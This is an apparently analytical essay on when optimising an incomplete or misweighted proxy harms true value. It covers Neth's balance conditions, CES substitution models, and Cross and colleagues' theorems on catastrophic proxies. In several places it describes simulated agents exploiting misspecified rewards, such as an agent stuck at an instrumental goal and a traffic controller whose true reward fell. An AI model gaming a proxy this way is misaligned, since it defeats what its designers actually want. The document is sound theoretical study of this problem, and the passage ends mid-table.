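With more attributes, Actual Balance is stronger than the conclusion requires. Under it, nothing could make up for reducing one particular attribute to its floor, even if everything else, including the other omitted attributes, were arranged as well as possible. That comes close to assuming that the attribute is indispensable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system, with its floors at zero, shows that harm can occur without this assumption. Suppose all four attributes start at 4, for a total of 16. With any one at zero, the other three can still total 17.3, so no attribute is indispensable and Actual Balance fails. Optimising a proxy that adds up revenue and quality nevertheless lowers the total to 14.1, which is worse than the start.

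A weaker condition covers this case, namely that every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors is worse than the status quo. Neth sometimes describes this version, as when he writes that minimising everything outside the proxy will make things worse. It is easier to believe, because losing several things at once is harder to make up for than losing one. But it supports the argument least when the proxy is nearly complete. If the recommender's proxy added up three of the four attributes, the recommender would end at 17.3, which is better than where it started. The argument is therefore strongest against crude measures such as step count, and weaker against an agent that has all but one human value, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky.

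The condition depends on how good the status quo is compared with the best world that lacks the attribute, so the word "balance" is also misleading. Happiness and beauty are equal at both (3, 3) and (2, 2), but the condition holds only at (3, 3). It also holds at (1, 4), worth 5, where they are far from balanced. A poor world has more to gain from lopsided improvement, so the same proxy can be useful at first and harmful once conditions are good.

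### Reasons to think the conditions hold

Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over limited resources. The true value function represents the best settlement for all the parties, and the proxy represents the best settlement for only those it includes. In this analogy, Minimal Balance means that at least one unrepresented party gets something in the best settlement for all. Neth finds this plausible and consistent with formal models of bargaining such as John Nash's.

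The analogy with Nash's model supports Minimal Balance only for someone who already believes that the best world spreads its resources widely. In Nash's model, the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so everyone gains something whenever that is possible. But the state with the highest true value can leave something at zero. When x and y share a budget of 5 and true value is x + 2y, the best state gives everything to y and is worth 10. Nash's rule, applied to gains of x and 2y, would divide the budget equally and produce a state worth only 7.5. The analogy also has no bearing on the status quo, so it can't support Actual Balance.

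Neth supports Actual Balance by appealing to Chesterton's fence. In a passage from G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929), reproduced in *Chesterton's fence*, a reformer wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A second, wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first has found out what the fence is for. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum generalises the principle to say that people should not make reforms until they understand the reasoning behind the existing state of affairs. Neth argues that the world may be far from ideal, but there is some reason for the way things are, and people who can't measure everything that matters should not change it radically.

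This is good advice for someone who doesn't know what an omitted attribute is for. But it is a rule about acting in ignorance, whereas Actual Balance is a claim about which states are better. Chesterton's wiser reformer accepts that the fence may turn out to be useless. The argument is stronger where people have adjusted an attribute over a long time and given up other things to keep it at its present level, as they do with sleep. The level they chose, unlike one that arose by accident, is evidence of what the attribute is worth to them.

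Economics offers more independent support. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) study workers who divide their attention among several tasks. Raising the reward for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that does not depend on measured performance, as opponents of paying teachers by test scores had argued. They derive this result from how workers respond to pay. The harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the case for rewarding the measurable one. They suggest that this may help to explain why incentive clauses are much rarer than simpler theories predict, but they do not show that a fixed wage is usually best.

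Neth calls the harm that comes from maximising a proxy *proxy failure*, a term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a 2024 article by John and colleagues. They describe a single pattern in governance, evolution and artificial intelligence, in which optimising an imperfect proxy creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. This pattern would explain why a proxy stops being a good guide, but it doesn't show that the outcome is worse than if the proxy had never been used.

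*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models AI risk using an assumption much like Actual Balance. It defines *contemporary value* as the best expected true value that an agent can achieve if its behaviour contains no information about the world or about what its designer wants. This is meant to represent the designer's position before deploying any AI. The paper compares it with the best expected result of competently maximising an objective that contains no such information, and considers scenarios in which this second value is far lower. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

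The illustration makes the assumption plausible for an objective unconnected to human preferences. A subset proxy is connected to them, because it counts some, and perhaps most, of the things people care about. Marklund and colleagues thus give a reason to expect a competent agent with an arbitrary goal to do worse than nothing, but this reason doesn't apply to a proxy that leaves out one attribute in ten.

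Neth uses his conditions to argue that a utility function rich enough to capture human values is too complicated to write down and use, while one simple enough to use is open to proxy failure. He infers that decision procedures based on maximising some function are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost–benefit analysis and to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. That inference depends on Actual Balance, or something close to it, and on an optimiser powerful enough to drive the omitted attributes to their floors. A charity that counts only lives saved per dollar controls a tiny share of the world's resources, so it can't push beauty or friendship anywhere near their floors. Neth allows that proxies may be acceptable for those who don't optimise too hard.

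## When is the outcome worthless rather than merely worse?

Once an attribute omitted from the proxy has fallen to its minimum, the damage depends on whether the other attributes can make up for it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system they mostly can, because revenue and quality still supply 71 per cent of the best possible total when diversity and well-being are at zero. By contrast, Yudkowsky thinks that a mind with every human value except boredom would create a future worth nothing.

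### From substitutes to necessities

Economists describe the range between these two cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

V = (s₁^ρ + s₂^ρ + … + sₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the non-negative levels of n attributes, and the number ρ (rho), at most 1, determines how easily one attribute replaces another. *Scalarization via utility functions in multi-objective optimization* (Lampariello, Sagratella and colleagues, 2024) uses the function to combine conflicting objectives into a single score and sets out its main cases.

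- At ρ = 1, value is the plain sum. The attributes are perfect substitutes, so a unit of one makes up exactly for a lost unit of another.
- As ρ approaches 0, the function turns into a product of the attributes, provided that the terms carry weights adding up to 1.
- As ρ falls towards minus infinity, value comes to depend only on the scarcest attribute.

When ρ ≤ 0, every attribute is indispensable, because the total value is zero if any attribute is zero. At ρ = 0, the total value is a product, so one zero factor makes it zero. When ρ is negative, s^ρ grows without limit as s falls to zero. The sum therefore also grows without limit, and raising it to the negative power 1/ρ brings the total value to zero.

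Attributes can be complements without being indispensable. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) defines two attributes as complements if improving both is worth more than the sum of improving each separately. If two attributes start at level 1 and ρ = 0.5, their combined value is 4. Raising either one to level 4 adds 5, but raising both adds 12 rather than 10, so they are complements. Neither is indispensable, though, because a world with one attribute at level 4 and the other at zero is still worth 4, the same as the starting point.

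### What remains of ten attributes after the loss of one

Suppose that a unit of any attribute uses one unit of a budget B, that all floors are zero, and that the agent maximises the CES formula over only J of the n attributes. By Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the omitted attributes end at zero. If ρ is below 1, the agent does best to divide the budget equally among the J attributes it counts, because a unit always adds more where there is less. (At ρ = 1, every division gives the same total.) For ρ above 0, true value is then

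(J · (B/J)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = B · J^((1−ρ)/ρ)

An agent that counted all n attributes would reach B · n^((1−ρ)/ρ). Dividing one by the other gives the share of value that survives:

share kept = (J/n)^((1−ρ)/ρ) for 0 < ρ ≤ 1, and zero for ρ ≤ 0

With a budget of 100 and ρ = 0.5, ten attributes at level 10 are worth 1,000, and nine at about 11.1 are worth 900.

| ρ | Keeping 9 of 10 | Keeping 5 of 10 | Keeping 1 of 10 |
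|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.2% | 0.0000001% |
| 0 or below | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This calculation is an illustration using a textbook function, not a published theorem about AI. It gives all attributes the same weight and price, and assumes every pair is equally easy to exchange. Unequal weights matter even at ρ = 1. In Neth's example, where the true value is x + 2y, an agent that ignores y loses half the value.

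*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines percentages of value by setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, then comparing other futures with gambles between those two. On this scale, a future worth 0.39 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 39 per cent chance of the best future and a 61 per cent chance of extinction. Someone could agree with the ranking of states in the CES example and still deny that such a future and such a gamble are equally good. Lampariello and colleagues allow for this with a further exponent, which controls how fast value grows when all attributes grow together. Setting it to one half raises 39 per cent to 62 per cent, but a value of zero stays zero whatever the exponent.

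The cases with ρ ≤ 0 violate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that true value rises strictly with every attribute, because raising one attribute adds nothing while another is at zero. Lampariello and colleagues claim that the CES function is strictly increasing at all levels, but this is false for negative ρ, since the states (0, 1) and (0, 2) are both worth zero. Theorem 1 still applies because the agent keeps every attribute in its proxy above zero, where the proxy does rise strictly.

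The assumption that value strictly increases with each attribute also conflicts with the literal version of Yudkowsky's claim. Under that assumption, losing one attribute can't reduce the world's value to its minimum while others remain above their floors, but it can bring it very close. At ρ = 0.01 the function is strictly increasing, and keeping nine of ten attributes preserves about 0.003 per cent of the value.

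An indispensable attribute makes the outcome worthless only if it falls close enough to zero. If the omitted attribute stops at 0.01, a thousandth of its best level, the world keeps about 55 per cent of its value at ρ = 0 but only 1 per cent at ρ = −1. How much a small remaining amount is worth therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured for human values.

### Arguments that some values are indispensable

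Yudkowsky's claim in *Value is Fragile* doesn't fit any single ρ, because he thinks that some omissions destroy everything and others do not. A mixed function fits better:

V = c · (s₁^ρ + … + s₉^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If c stands for consciousness and ρ = 0.5, losing c leaves no value, while losing one of the other nine attributes leaves 89 per cent of it. *In Praise of Boredom* suggests that the list of indispensable attributes may be short. Yudkowsky writes there that if an alien species had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness, humans might even want to be friends with it.

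Consciousness is his strongest example because many other goods seem to need someone to experience them. The philosopher G. E. Moore gave an earlier account of this kind of dependence in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. Moore thought this whole has great value, though the object has comparatively little if nobody is aware of it, and awareness alone also has little.

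Moore's account supports complements more clearly than it supports necessities. He also asked readers to compare a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anyone would ever see, and judged the beautiful one better. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks a universe without witnesses might as well not exist. In an organic unity, added pleasure can also make the whole worse, as in cruelty, the enjoyment of another's pain, which Moore counted among the great evils. No CES function can represent this, because increasing an attribute never lowers the function's value.

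Value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values, implies that a proxy can leave one out, but not how much is lost when it does, so it isn't by itself an argument for fragility. Neth connects pluralism to the formal models by suggesting that their attributes can be read as dimensions of value. In his main example, total value is happiness plus beauty, and with both floors at zero, an agent that ignores beauty still keeps 64 per cent of the best total.

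Some people also deny that the futures Yudkowsky describes would be worthless. Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reports that several of his friends endorse endlessly repeated bliss, or perfect experiences without any contact with reality. For them, novelty and real discoveries are not attributes of the true value function, so omitting them loses nothing. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that these friends and Yudkowsky would agree after enough reflection. He finds much less dissent about consciousness. The disagreement therefore weakens the cases of boredom and real discoveries more than the case of a world without conscious beings.

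Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for a product model of value doesn't rely on any particular missing ingredient. They propose that factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity multiply, so a future of happy and free clones could fall far short of the ideal. In their toy version, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, a future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

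The toy model gives low values even when no factor is missing, because it multiplies several middling scores. How low they are depends on how one counts the factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would have almost none of the value of the best. Yet we have no factual basis for deciding whether health and freedom from pain are one factor or two. Taking the fifth root of the product leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, but raises the value of a future that scores 0.5 on all five factors from 0.03 to 0.5. The toy model is better evidence about omissions, since a factor at zero makes a future worthless with or without the root.

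They also give the example of someone who has health, money and good relationships but suffers from severe depression. This person's well-being may be closer to that of the median life than to that of the best lives. Freedom from depression is plausibly a complement to the other goods, but it is not a necessity, because the median life is far from worthless.

### What people will pay for nature

Environmental economists have tried to measure how well manufactured goods can replace what ecosystems provide, such as clean water or woodland to walk in. In a CES function with equal weights, someone who has an amount m of manufactured goods and an amount e of nature would give up (m/e)^(1−ρ) units of goods per unit of nature for a small increase in nature. If m doubles while e stays the same, this willingness to pay doesn't change at ρ = 1, rises by 41 per cent at ρ = 0.5, and doubles at ρ = 0.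 How fast willingness to pay rises with income is therefore evidence about ρ.

*Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (2023) applies this reasoning to surveys from around the world of what people would pay for ecosystem services. It treats substitutability as limited and cites Drupp and Hänsel's estimate that this makes non-market goods 2 to 4 per cent more expensive each year relative to market goods.

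Drupp's *Limits to Substitution between Ecosystem Services and Manufactured Goods* finds an average elasticity of substitution of two at the start of the period it models. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is 0.5. In the table's row for that value, an outcome that keeps nine of ten attributes retains 90 per cent of the value. Taken alone, the estimate suggests that most of the value would remain.

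But Drupp also finds that the elasticity declines over time towards complementarity. His model includes a subsistence requirement, a minimum amount of ecosystem services that people need, and the relative price of these services grows without bound as consumption falls towards that minimum. *Subsistence, Substitutability and Sustainability in Consumption* derives the same pattern for individual preferences, with other goods compensating less well the closer a person is to the requirement. A constant ρ can't capture this. Surveys record small trades by people who still have plenty of nature, whereas the proxy models concern an attribute at its floor, where substitution may work much less well.

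This research gives the best numerical evidence on the question, but it covers only one pair of goods. It doesn't cover others, such as friendship against knowledge or novelty against pleasure.

### When value adds up

On an additive view, a large part of value survives, but it matters what is being added. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, notes that various philosophers accept impartial and additive moral views. He means adding up value across humanity's future, rather than adding separate goods such as happiness and beauty. Someone can add up the value of lives and still hold that, within each life, happiness is worth nothing without autonomy.

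When a proxy omits something, much of the value normally survives only if value adds up across attributes as well as across places. If an agent runs nine tenths of the world badly and one tenth well, adding across places preserves the value of the good tenth. But if the agent leaves out autonomy everywhere, and a life without autonomy has no value, the total is zero however many lives there are. Omissions from a proxy are normally of this second kind because the agent uses the same proxy everywhere.

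Moorhouse and MacAskill give another reason why little value may remain even if value is additive. They think the best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than almost all others, so a universe full of second-rate goods could be worth a tiny fraction of the ideal. They partly support this with a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence for a claim about resource use across the universe, and intensity isn't the same as value. Still, their argument shows that perfect substitution guarantees a large remainder only if the surviving attributes produce value at a rate comparable to the lost ones.

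### Worse than nothing

A worthless future is about as good as an empty universe, and an actively bad one is worse. An actively bad future can arise without any wish to do harm, if suffering is a by-product of something the proxy counts. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the present-day example of animal farming, which makes the lives of tens of billions of animals a year miserable. Farms that maximise cheap meat cause this suffering because preventing it costs money. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being of the last few centuries.

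Which attributes a proxy omits can matter more than how many it omits. In Yudkowsky's future without subjective experience, nobody enjoys anything, but nobody suffers either. An agent that valued conscious minds but ignored their pain would be closer to human values, yet it could produce a much worse future.

Neither the CES function nor a product of factors between 0 and 1 can represent an outcome that is worse than worthless, because their values never fall below zero. A product can do so if one factor is allowed to be negative. For example, if value is average well-being multiplied by population, and average well-being is negative, then increasing the population makes the world worse. Only one factor can be allowed to be negative, because two negative factors would multiply to give a positive value.

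Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model can represent negative value if freedom from suffering is included as an attribute with a low minimum. True value can then fall as far as that minimum allows. In the farming case, it should stop falling once worse conditions no longer save money. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model also allows outcomes worse than nothing, since expected true value can tend to minus infinity.

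Cross and colleagues put all true values between 0 and 1, which hides the distinction but doesn't rule it out. The worst state in their model has the value 0 whether it is an empty universe or one full of torment, so "catastrophic" covers both. To draw the distinction, one would have to mark the value of an empty universe on the scale, say at 0.4, and ask whether the proxy is η-catastrophic for some η below that value.

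Once a model includes bad things, whether an outcome is worthless or merely worse depends on how the model combines them with good things. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two methods for views on which value has an upper limit. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the limit, while separate aggregation applies a limit to each before combining them. They describe a choice between ten units of good with one of bad, and five units of good with none. Suppose, for illustration, that x units of good are worth x/(1 + x), which levels off at 1, and that x units of bad subtract the same amount. Joint aggregation then favours the first option, valuing it at 0.90 and the second at about 0.83. Separate aggregation favours the second, valuing the first at about 0.41 and the second at about 0.83.

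| | Joint aggregation | Separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, a flourishing civilisation spread across all reachable stars could lose over half its value through one star system's worth of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation more natural and doubt that the badness of bad things has any meaningful limit.

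These choices affect which risks are worth taking. One example is a view on which the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. About a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst future then cancels out a near-certainty of the best. If the worst future were worth zero, the same gamble would be almost as good as a guarantee of the best future.

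## Is it enough for the agent to value everything we value?

In Yudkowsky's ruined futures, and in the worlds that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, the agent ignores something people care about. Neth points out that an agent that values everything we value can still give those things the wrong weights. For example, if true value is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β, a designer might use x + y as a proxy.

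Designers already do something like this. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a method for training language models on several objectives at once by putting them on a common scale and adding them with equal weight. The paper lists the equal weighting as a limitation, because it can cause trouble when some objectives matter more than others, as with safety and style.

### The right list at the wrong exchange rates

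Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Cross and colleagues treat true value as a continuous, strictly increasing function U of a finite list of attributes. A **tradeoff proxy** is any other continuous function V that is strictly increasing in every attribute on the same list. The rankings given by U and V can therefore differ only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Cross and colleagues don't use a cost function, so the feasible set can have any bounded shape.

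Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant. It buys ingredients within a budget and prepares the meals. It cares about the number of meals served and about overall customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers more but cost more, so buying them reduces the number of meals the agent can serve.

The **Pareto frontier** is the set of feasible combinations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. For the restaurant, it is a curve from a few excellent meals to a very large number of terrible ones. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists for a bounded feasible set if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less (Theorem 6.1).

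At one end of the restaurant's frontier, the agent serves as many meals as the budget allows and satisfaction is at its minimum. By the theorem, some function that increases with both meals and satisfaction is highest at that point. Owners who wanted a compromise between the two would be badly disappointed, even though the agent values everything they value.

### Why the agent can end anywhere on the frontier

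One half of the proof shows that a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier. Suppose the proxy were highest at a point off the frontier. Some other feasible point would then have more of one attribute and no less of any other, so the proxy would be higher there, which is a contradiction. If the proxy is η-catastrophic, the true value at its highest point must be η or less, just as in a finite world. (The frontier may include points that the world can approach but never quite reach. For these, Cross and colleagues use an optimiser that moves along a sequence of ever closer states.)

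The other half starts from any frontier point s* worth η or less and builds a proxy that is highest only there. With two attributes, the construction is easy to draw:

1. Mark the quadrant above and to the right of s*, which contains every combination with at least as much of both attributes. Because s* is on the frontier, the feasible set touches this quadrant only at s*.
2. Everywhere else there is a gap between the quadrant and the feasible set. Draw a curve through s* that stays inside the gap and always slopes downwards.
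3. Give every point on the curve a proxy score of 0. Slide the whole curve diagonally, adding k to both attributes, and give the points on the shifted copy a score of k.

The resulting proxy is strictly increasing, because no point on a downward-sloping curve has more of both attributes than another. It is continuous, because the score never changes by more than the largest change in any attribute. Every feasible point except s* lies below the original curve and so scores less than 0. Unlimited optimisation therefore brings expected true value to that of s*.

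Most of the full proof shows how to make the curve fit a gap that may narrow and widen irregularly, in any number of dimensions. The feasible set needs no special shape for this, so the theorem covers every point on the frontier.

### True value on a quarter disc

Cross and colleagues mention a true value of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b, but they don't specify a feasible set for the agent. Suppose it is the quarter disc a² + b² ≤ 1, with neither attribute below zero. The figures in this example follow from that assumption by simple arithmetic.

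True value is highest, at 2.24, when a = 0.89 and b = 0.45. The proxy a + 2b is highest when a = 0.45 and b = 0.89, where true value is 1.79. The lowest true value on the frontier is 1, when a = 0 and b = 1. The lowest in the whole region is 0, when both attributes are zero, but no tradeoff proxy is highest there because every other point has more of at least one attribute.

The next table fixes the proxy's weight on b at 1 and lowers its weight on a. The correct weight on a is 2. A weight of 0.5 gives the same ranking as a + 2b.

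| Proxy's weight on a | Final a | Final b | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 46% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 45% |

The last row is a subset proxy, and the row above it is almost as bad. In this world, as the weight on a shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the one that Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predicts for an omitted attribute. If an agent's weight on a is one hundredth of its weight on b, the agent still values everything people value, but almost none of a remains. If a is indispensable, nearly all the value is lost as well.

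A complete list of attributes guarantees only that the agent ends on the frontier. That rules out waste, but the result can still be worse than the status quo. If the world starts with both attributes at 0.6, it is worth 1.80 and isn't on the frontier. Optimising the proxy a + 2b moves it to the frontier but lowers its value to 1.79.

Including everything we value in the proxy helps most when the attributes don't compete. If a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1 independently, the frontier is a single point with both at 1, and optimising any tradeoff proxy reaches it, however small the proxy's weight on a. Optimising a proxy that omits a may leave a at any level. Cross and colleagues call regions that have no η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy "sturdy" and consider them unnatural, and they are surely right that it is unusual for the things we value not to compete.

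### What a weighted sum can't reach

On the quarter disc, maximising a weighted sum with positive weights never drives a all the way to zero, but maximising the proxy b + a³/3 does. Although this proxy increases with both attributes, the first small amounts of a add so little that giving up any b for them lowers the score. Its maximum is therefore at a = 0 and b = 1, where true value is exactly 1. Theorem 6.1 needs functions of this kind, because it allows the agent's exchange rate between the attributes to vary from point to point.

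The difference is larger when the frontier curves inwards, as it might if a restaurant that tries to be both cheap and excellent does badly at both. Take the region √a + √b ≤ 1, again with neither attribute below zero and a true value of 2a + b. Any weighted sum is highest at one of the two ends of the frontier, which are worth 2 and 1. But the worst frontier point is in between, at a = 1/9 and b = 4/9, and is worth only 0.67. The proxy min(4a, b) + 0.1(a + b), which depends mostly on the smaller of 4a and b, is highest at this point.

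*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a paper on training medical AI models, treats this limitation as a defect. It cites theoretical work by Lu and colleagues showing that fixed weights can reach only the parts of the frontier on its convex hull, the outline left after bridging any dents with straight lines. A designer who wants a compromise inside a dent can't get it with any choice of fixed weights. But the same limitation rules out some bad outcomes, and here it keeps true value from falling below 1.

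### When the agent can reach the very bottom

Full catastrophe requires the worst feasible state to be on the frontier. By Corollary 6.1, the feasible set must contain a point with no other feasible point above or below it, where "above" means having more of at least one attribute and no less of any. If such a point exists, one can choose a true value function that is lowest there and a tradeoff proxy that is highest there.

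Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a rhombus. One such rhombus has corners (a, b) at (0, 3), (2, 2), (3, 0) and (1, 1). If true value is a + 3b, the corners have values 9, 8, 3 and 4, respectively. The proxy 3a + b is highest at (3, 0), which is the worst state in the region.

The paper calls such regions "possible, but not terribly natural". The rhombus is unnatural because you can't lower a from (3, 0) without raising b, so there is no way to simply waste things. A restaurant, by contrast, can always waste food by burning it. Wherever waste is possible, a state that is bad on every count will be worse than anything on the frontier, and an agent optimising a tradeoff proxy will avoid it.

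However, waste is impossible for one ordinary kind of attribute, a share of a fixed total. For example, the shares of time an agent spends in each possible state always add up to 1, so more of one means less of another. Every feasible combination is therefore on the frontier, and a guarantee that the agent will reach the frontier doesn't rule out any of them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a world that one can read in this way, though they don't use the language of attributes. An agent moves between three states:

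- a common state with a reward of 0, which takes a long time to leave
- an instrumental goal with a reward of −1, which the agent must pass through to reach the terminal goal
- a terminal goal with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The human wants the highest average reward, which the agent gets by going round this circuit. Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of M/20 at the instrumental goal, as if the means were partly an end. If M is large enough and the common state takes long enough to leave, the agent scores higher on the proxy by staying at the instrumental goal forever. Its true average reward is then −1, the lowest possible.

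This is a tradeoff proxy despite the negative reward. The shares of time add up to 1, so adding 2 to every reward leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged and makes both functions strictly increasing in every share. A tradeoff proxy can therefore be fully catastrophic in a simple world that nobody designed around Corollary 6.1. The example also shows that a complete list may mean little, because anyone can make one by counting the time spent in every state, whether or not people value those states for themselves.

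### What accurate weights would add

Theorem 6.1 puts no limit on how wrong the agent's exchange rates may be. Such a limit guarantees a share of the best possible true value if the true and proxy utilities are weighted sums with positive weights and no attribute can be negative. Let r be the largest ratio of a proxy weight to the corresponding true weight, divided by the smallest such ratio. The agent then achieves at least 1/r of the best possible true value, whatever the shape of the feasible set.

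To see why, we can rescale the proxy so that its smallest ratio is 1, which doesn't affect what the agent chooses. The proxy score of any state now lies between its true value and r times its true value. The state the agent chooses has a proxy score at least as high as that of the truly best state, so its true value is at least 1/r of the best state's.

If the proxy is a + 2b and the true value is 2a + b, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, so r is 4 and the guarantee is 25 per cent. On the quarter disc, the agent keeps 80 per cent. But if the only options were one unit of a or slightly more than half a unit of b, it would choose b and keep barely more than 25 per cent. As one weight shrinks towards zero, r grows without limit and the guarantee falls towards zero.

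Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general bound that doesn't require weighted sums. It implies that if the proxy is never wrong by more than ε about any option, maximising it loses at most 2ε, because the agent may overrate its choice by up to ε and underrate the best option by up to ε. Overrating is the more dangerous error, since overrating a single bad option can cause a large loss, while underrating many options does little harm if the proxy scores one good option accurately.

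On the quarter disc, if both weights are within 0.1 of the correct ones, the proxy is never wrong by more than about 0.14, so the loss can't exceed 0.28. The actual loss is far smaller (0.004 with weights of 1.9 and 1.1 instead of 2 and 1) because the frontier is curved, so a slight change in the weights moves the agent only a short way along it.

Optimisation behaves differently when the feasible set has corners. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study agents in finite environments, where the possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners. They measure the proxy's error as the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, counting only directions in which policies can differ. At an angle of zero, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically. As the angle grows, the policy that maximises the proxy may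 stay at the same corner until the angle passes a critical size, then jump to another.

In the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, the critical angle is tiny. Suppose M is 1,000 and the common state takes 100 steps to leave on average. One circuit takes 102 steps and yields a total reward of 999, an average of about 9.8 per step. The proxy gives 50 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 10.3 for going round the circuit, so the agent stays.

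The proxy's error at the instrumental goal is 51, about 5 per cent of the largest reward, but the average rewards the agent can achieve range only from −1 to 9.8. The 2ε bound allows a loss of 102, nearly ten times that range, so it offers no protection here. A small error in the weights is reassuring only if it is small compared with the differences in true value between the available outcomes.

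Experiments with simulated agents suggest that wrong weights are often harmless but sometimes harmful. Karwowski and colleagues made proxies of varying quality by mixing true rewards with random ones. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, more optimisation eventually lowered the true reward. Many of those proxies were much worse than slightly misweighted ones, so the figure doesn't show how often small errors cause harm.

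Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, test misweighting more directly. Of the nine faulty proxies they built for simulated tasks, four counted the right things but gave them the wrong weights. In their summary, they record a drop in true reward for only one of the four, a traffic controller with too small a penalty for lane changes. They list as harmless a case in which an agent played the Atari game Riverraid with too small a penalty for jerky movement, but they also report that longer training eventually lowered that agent's true reward.

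Their simulated pandemic allows a rough comparison between underweighting a value and omitting it. True reward didn't drop when the policymaker gave too little weight to health costs, but it did when the policymaker ignored political costs altogether. We would expect this if omission is the extreme case of underweighting. However, the two proxies mishandled different attributes, so we can't tell whether the difference came from the size of the error or the importance of the neglected attribute.

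## How closely must the proxy agree with our values, state by state?

An agent that values everything we value, but gives those things the wrong relative weights, may misjudge nearly every state of the world. A stricter requirement is that the proxy score almost every state almost correctly. Cross and colleagues study this requirement in two models where researchers can't make an agent's value function identical to the human one, but can guarantee that it passes a test of how often the two disagree. The researchers then release the agent to optimise the world. Cross and colleagues ask how strict the test must be to exclude every catastrophic proxy, meaning one whose unlimited optimisation ends at the lowest true value whichever optimiser the agent uses.

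### Finite worlds

The first model has a finite number of states, |X|. True value and the proxy share a fixed scale from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best imaginable, though no state has to reach either end. A proxy passes the test if its score differs from true value, by any amount, in at most a fraction β of the states.

Theorem 4.1 covers worlds in which no state has the perfect value of exactly 1. If true value varies between states, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|.

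To prove this, we give the worst state a score of 1 and leave every other score unchanged. The worst state is now alone at the top of the proxy's ranking, so unlimited optimisation leads there, although the proxy is wrong about only one of the |X| states. If β is below 1/|X|, the test allows no errors, so only the true value function passes.

If some states are perfect, the test can be looser. Theorem 4.2 assumes that true value takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy can then pass if and only if

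β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / |X|

For unlimited optimisation to be catastrophic, the proxy must score every perfect state below 1. Otherwise a perfect state would be among its top-ranked states, and some optimiser would end there. If these were the only errors, the top-ranked states would have to be worst states with their correct scores. Every imperfect state would then be as bad as the worst, so true value would take only two values. If true value takes more than two values, at least one further error is therefore necessary. One is enough, because the proxy can score every perfect state 0 and one of the worst states 1.

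Cross and colleagues explain the looser threshold by saying that people who regard many states as perfect are less picky about where they end up. The theorem supports this only for states worth exactly 1. If a million states were worth 0.999 and none were perfect, raising the worst state's score to 1 would still make the proxy rank it highest, so a single error would again be enough for catastrophe. Perfect states protect against this because the scale stops at 1, so the proxy cannot score a bad state above a perfect one.

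### Two trains and two switches

Cross and colleagues illustrate the finite model with a railway junction where an agent sets one switch for each of two approaching trains. People would like both trains to go straight on. An unnecessary turn delays a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | True value | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
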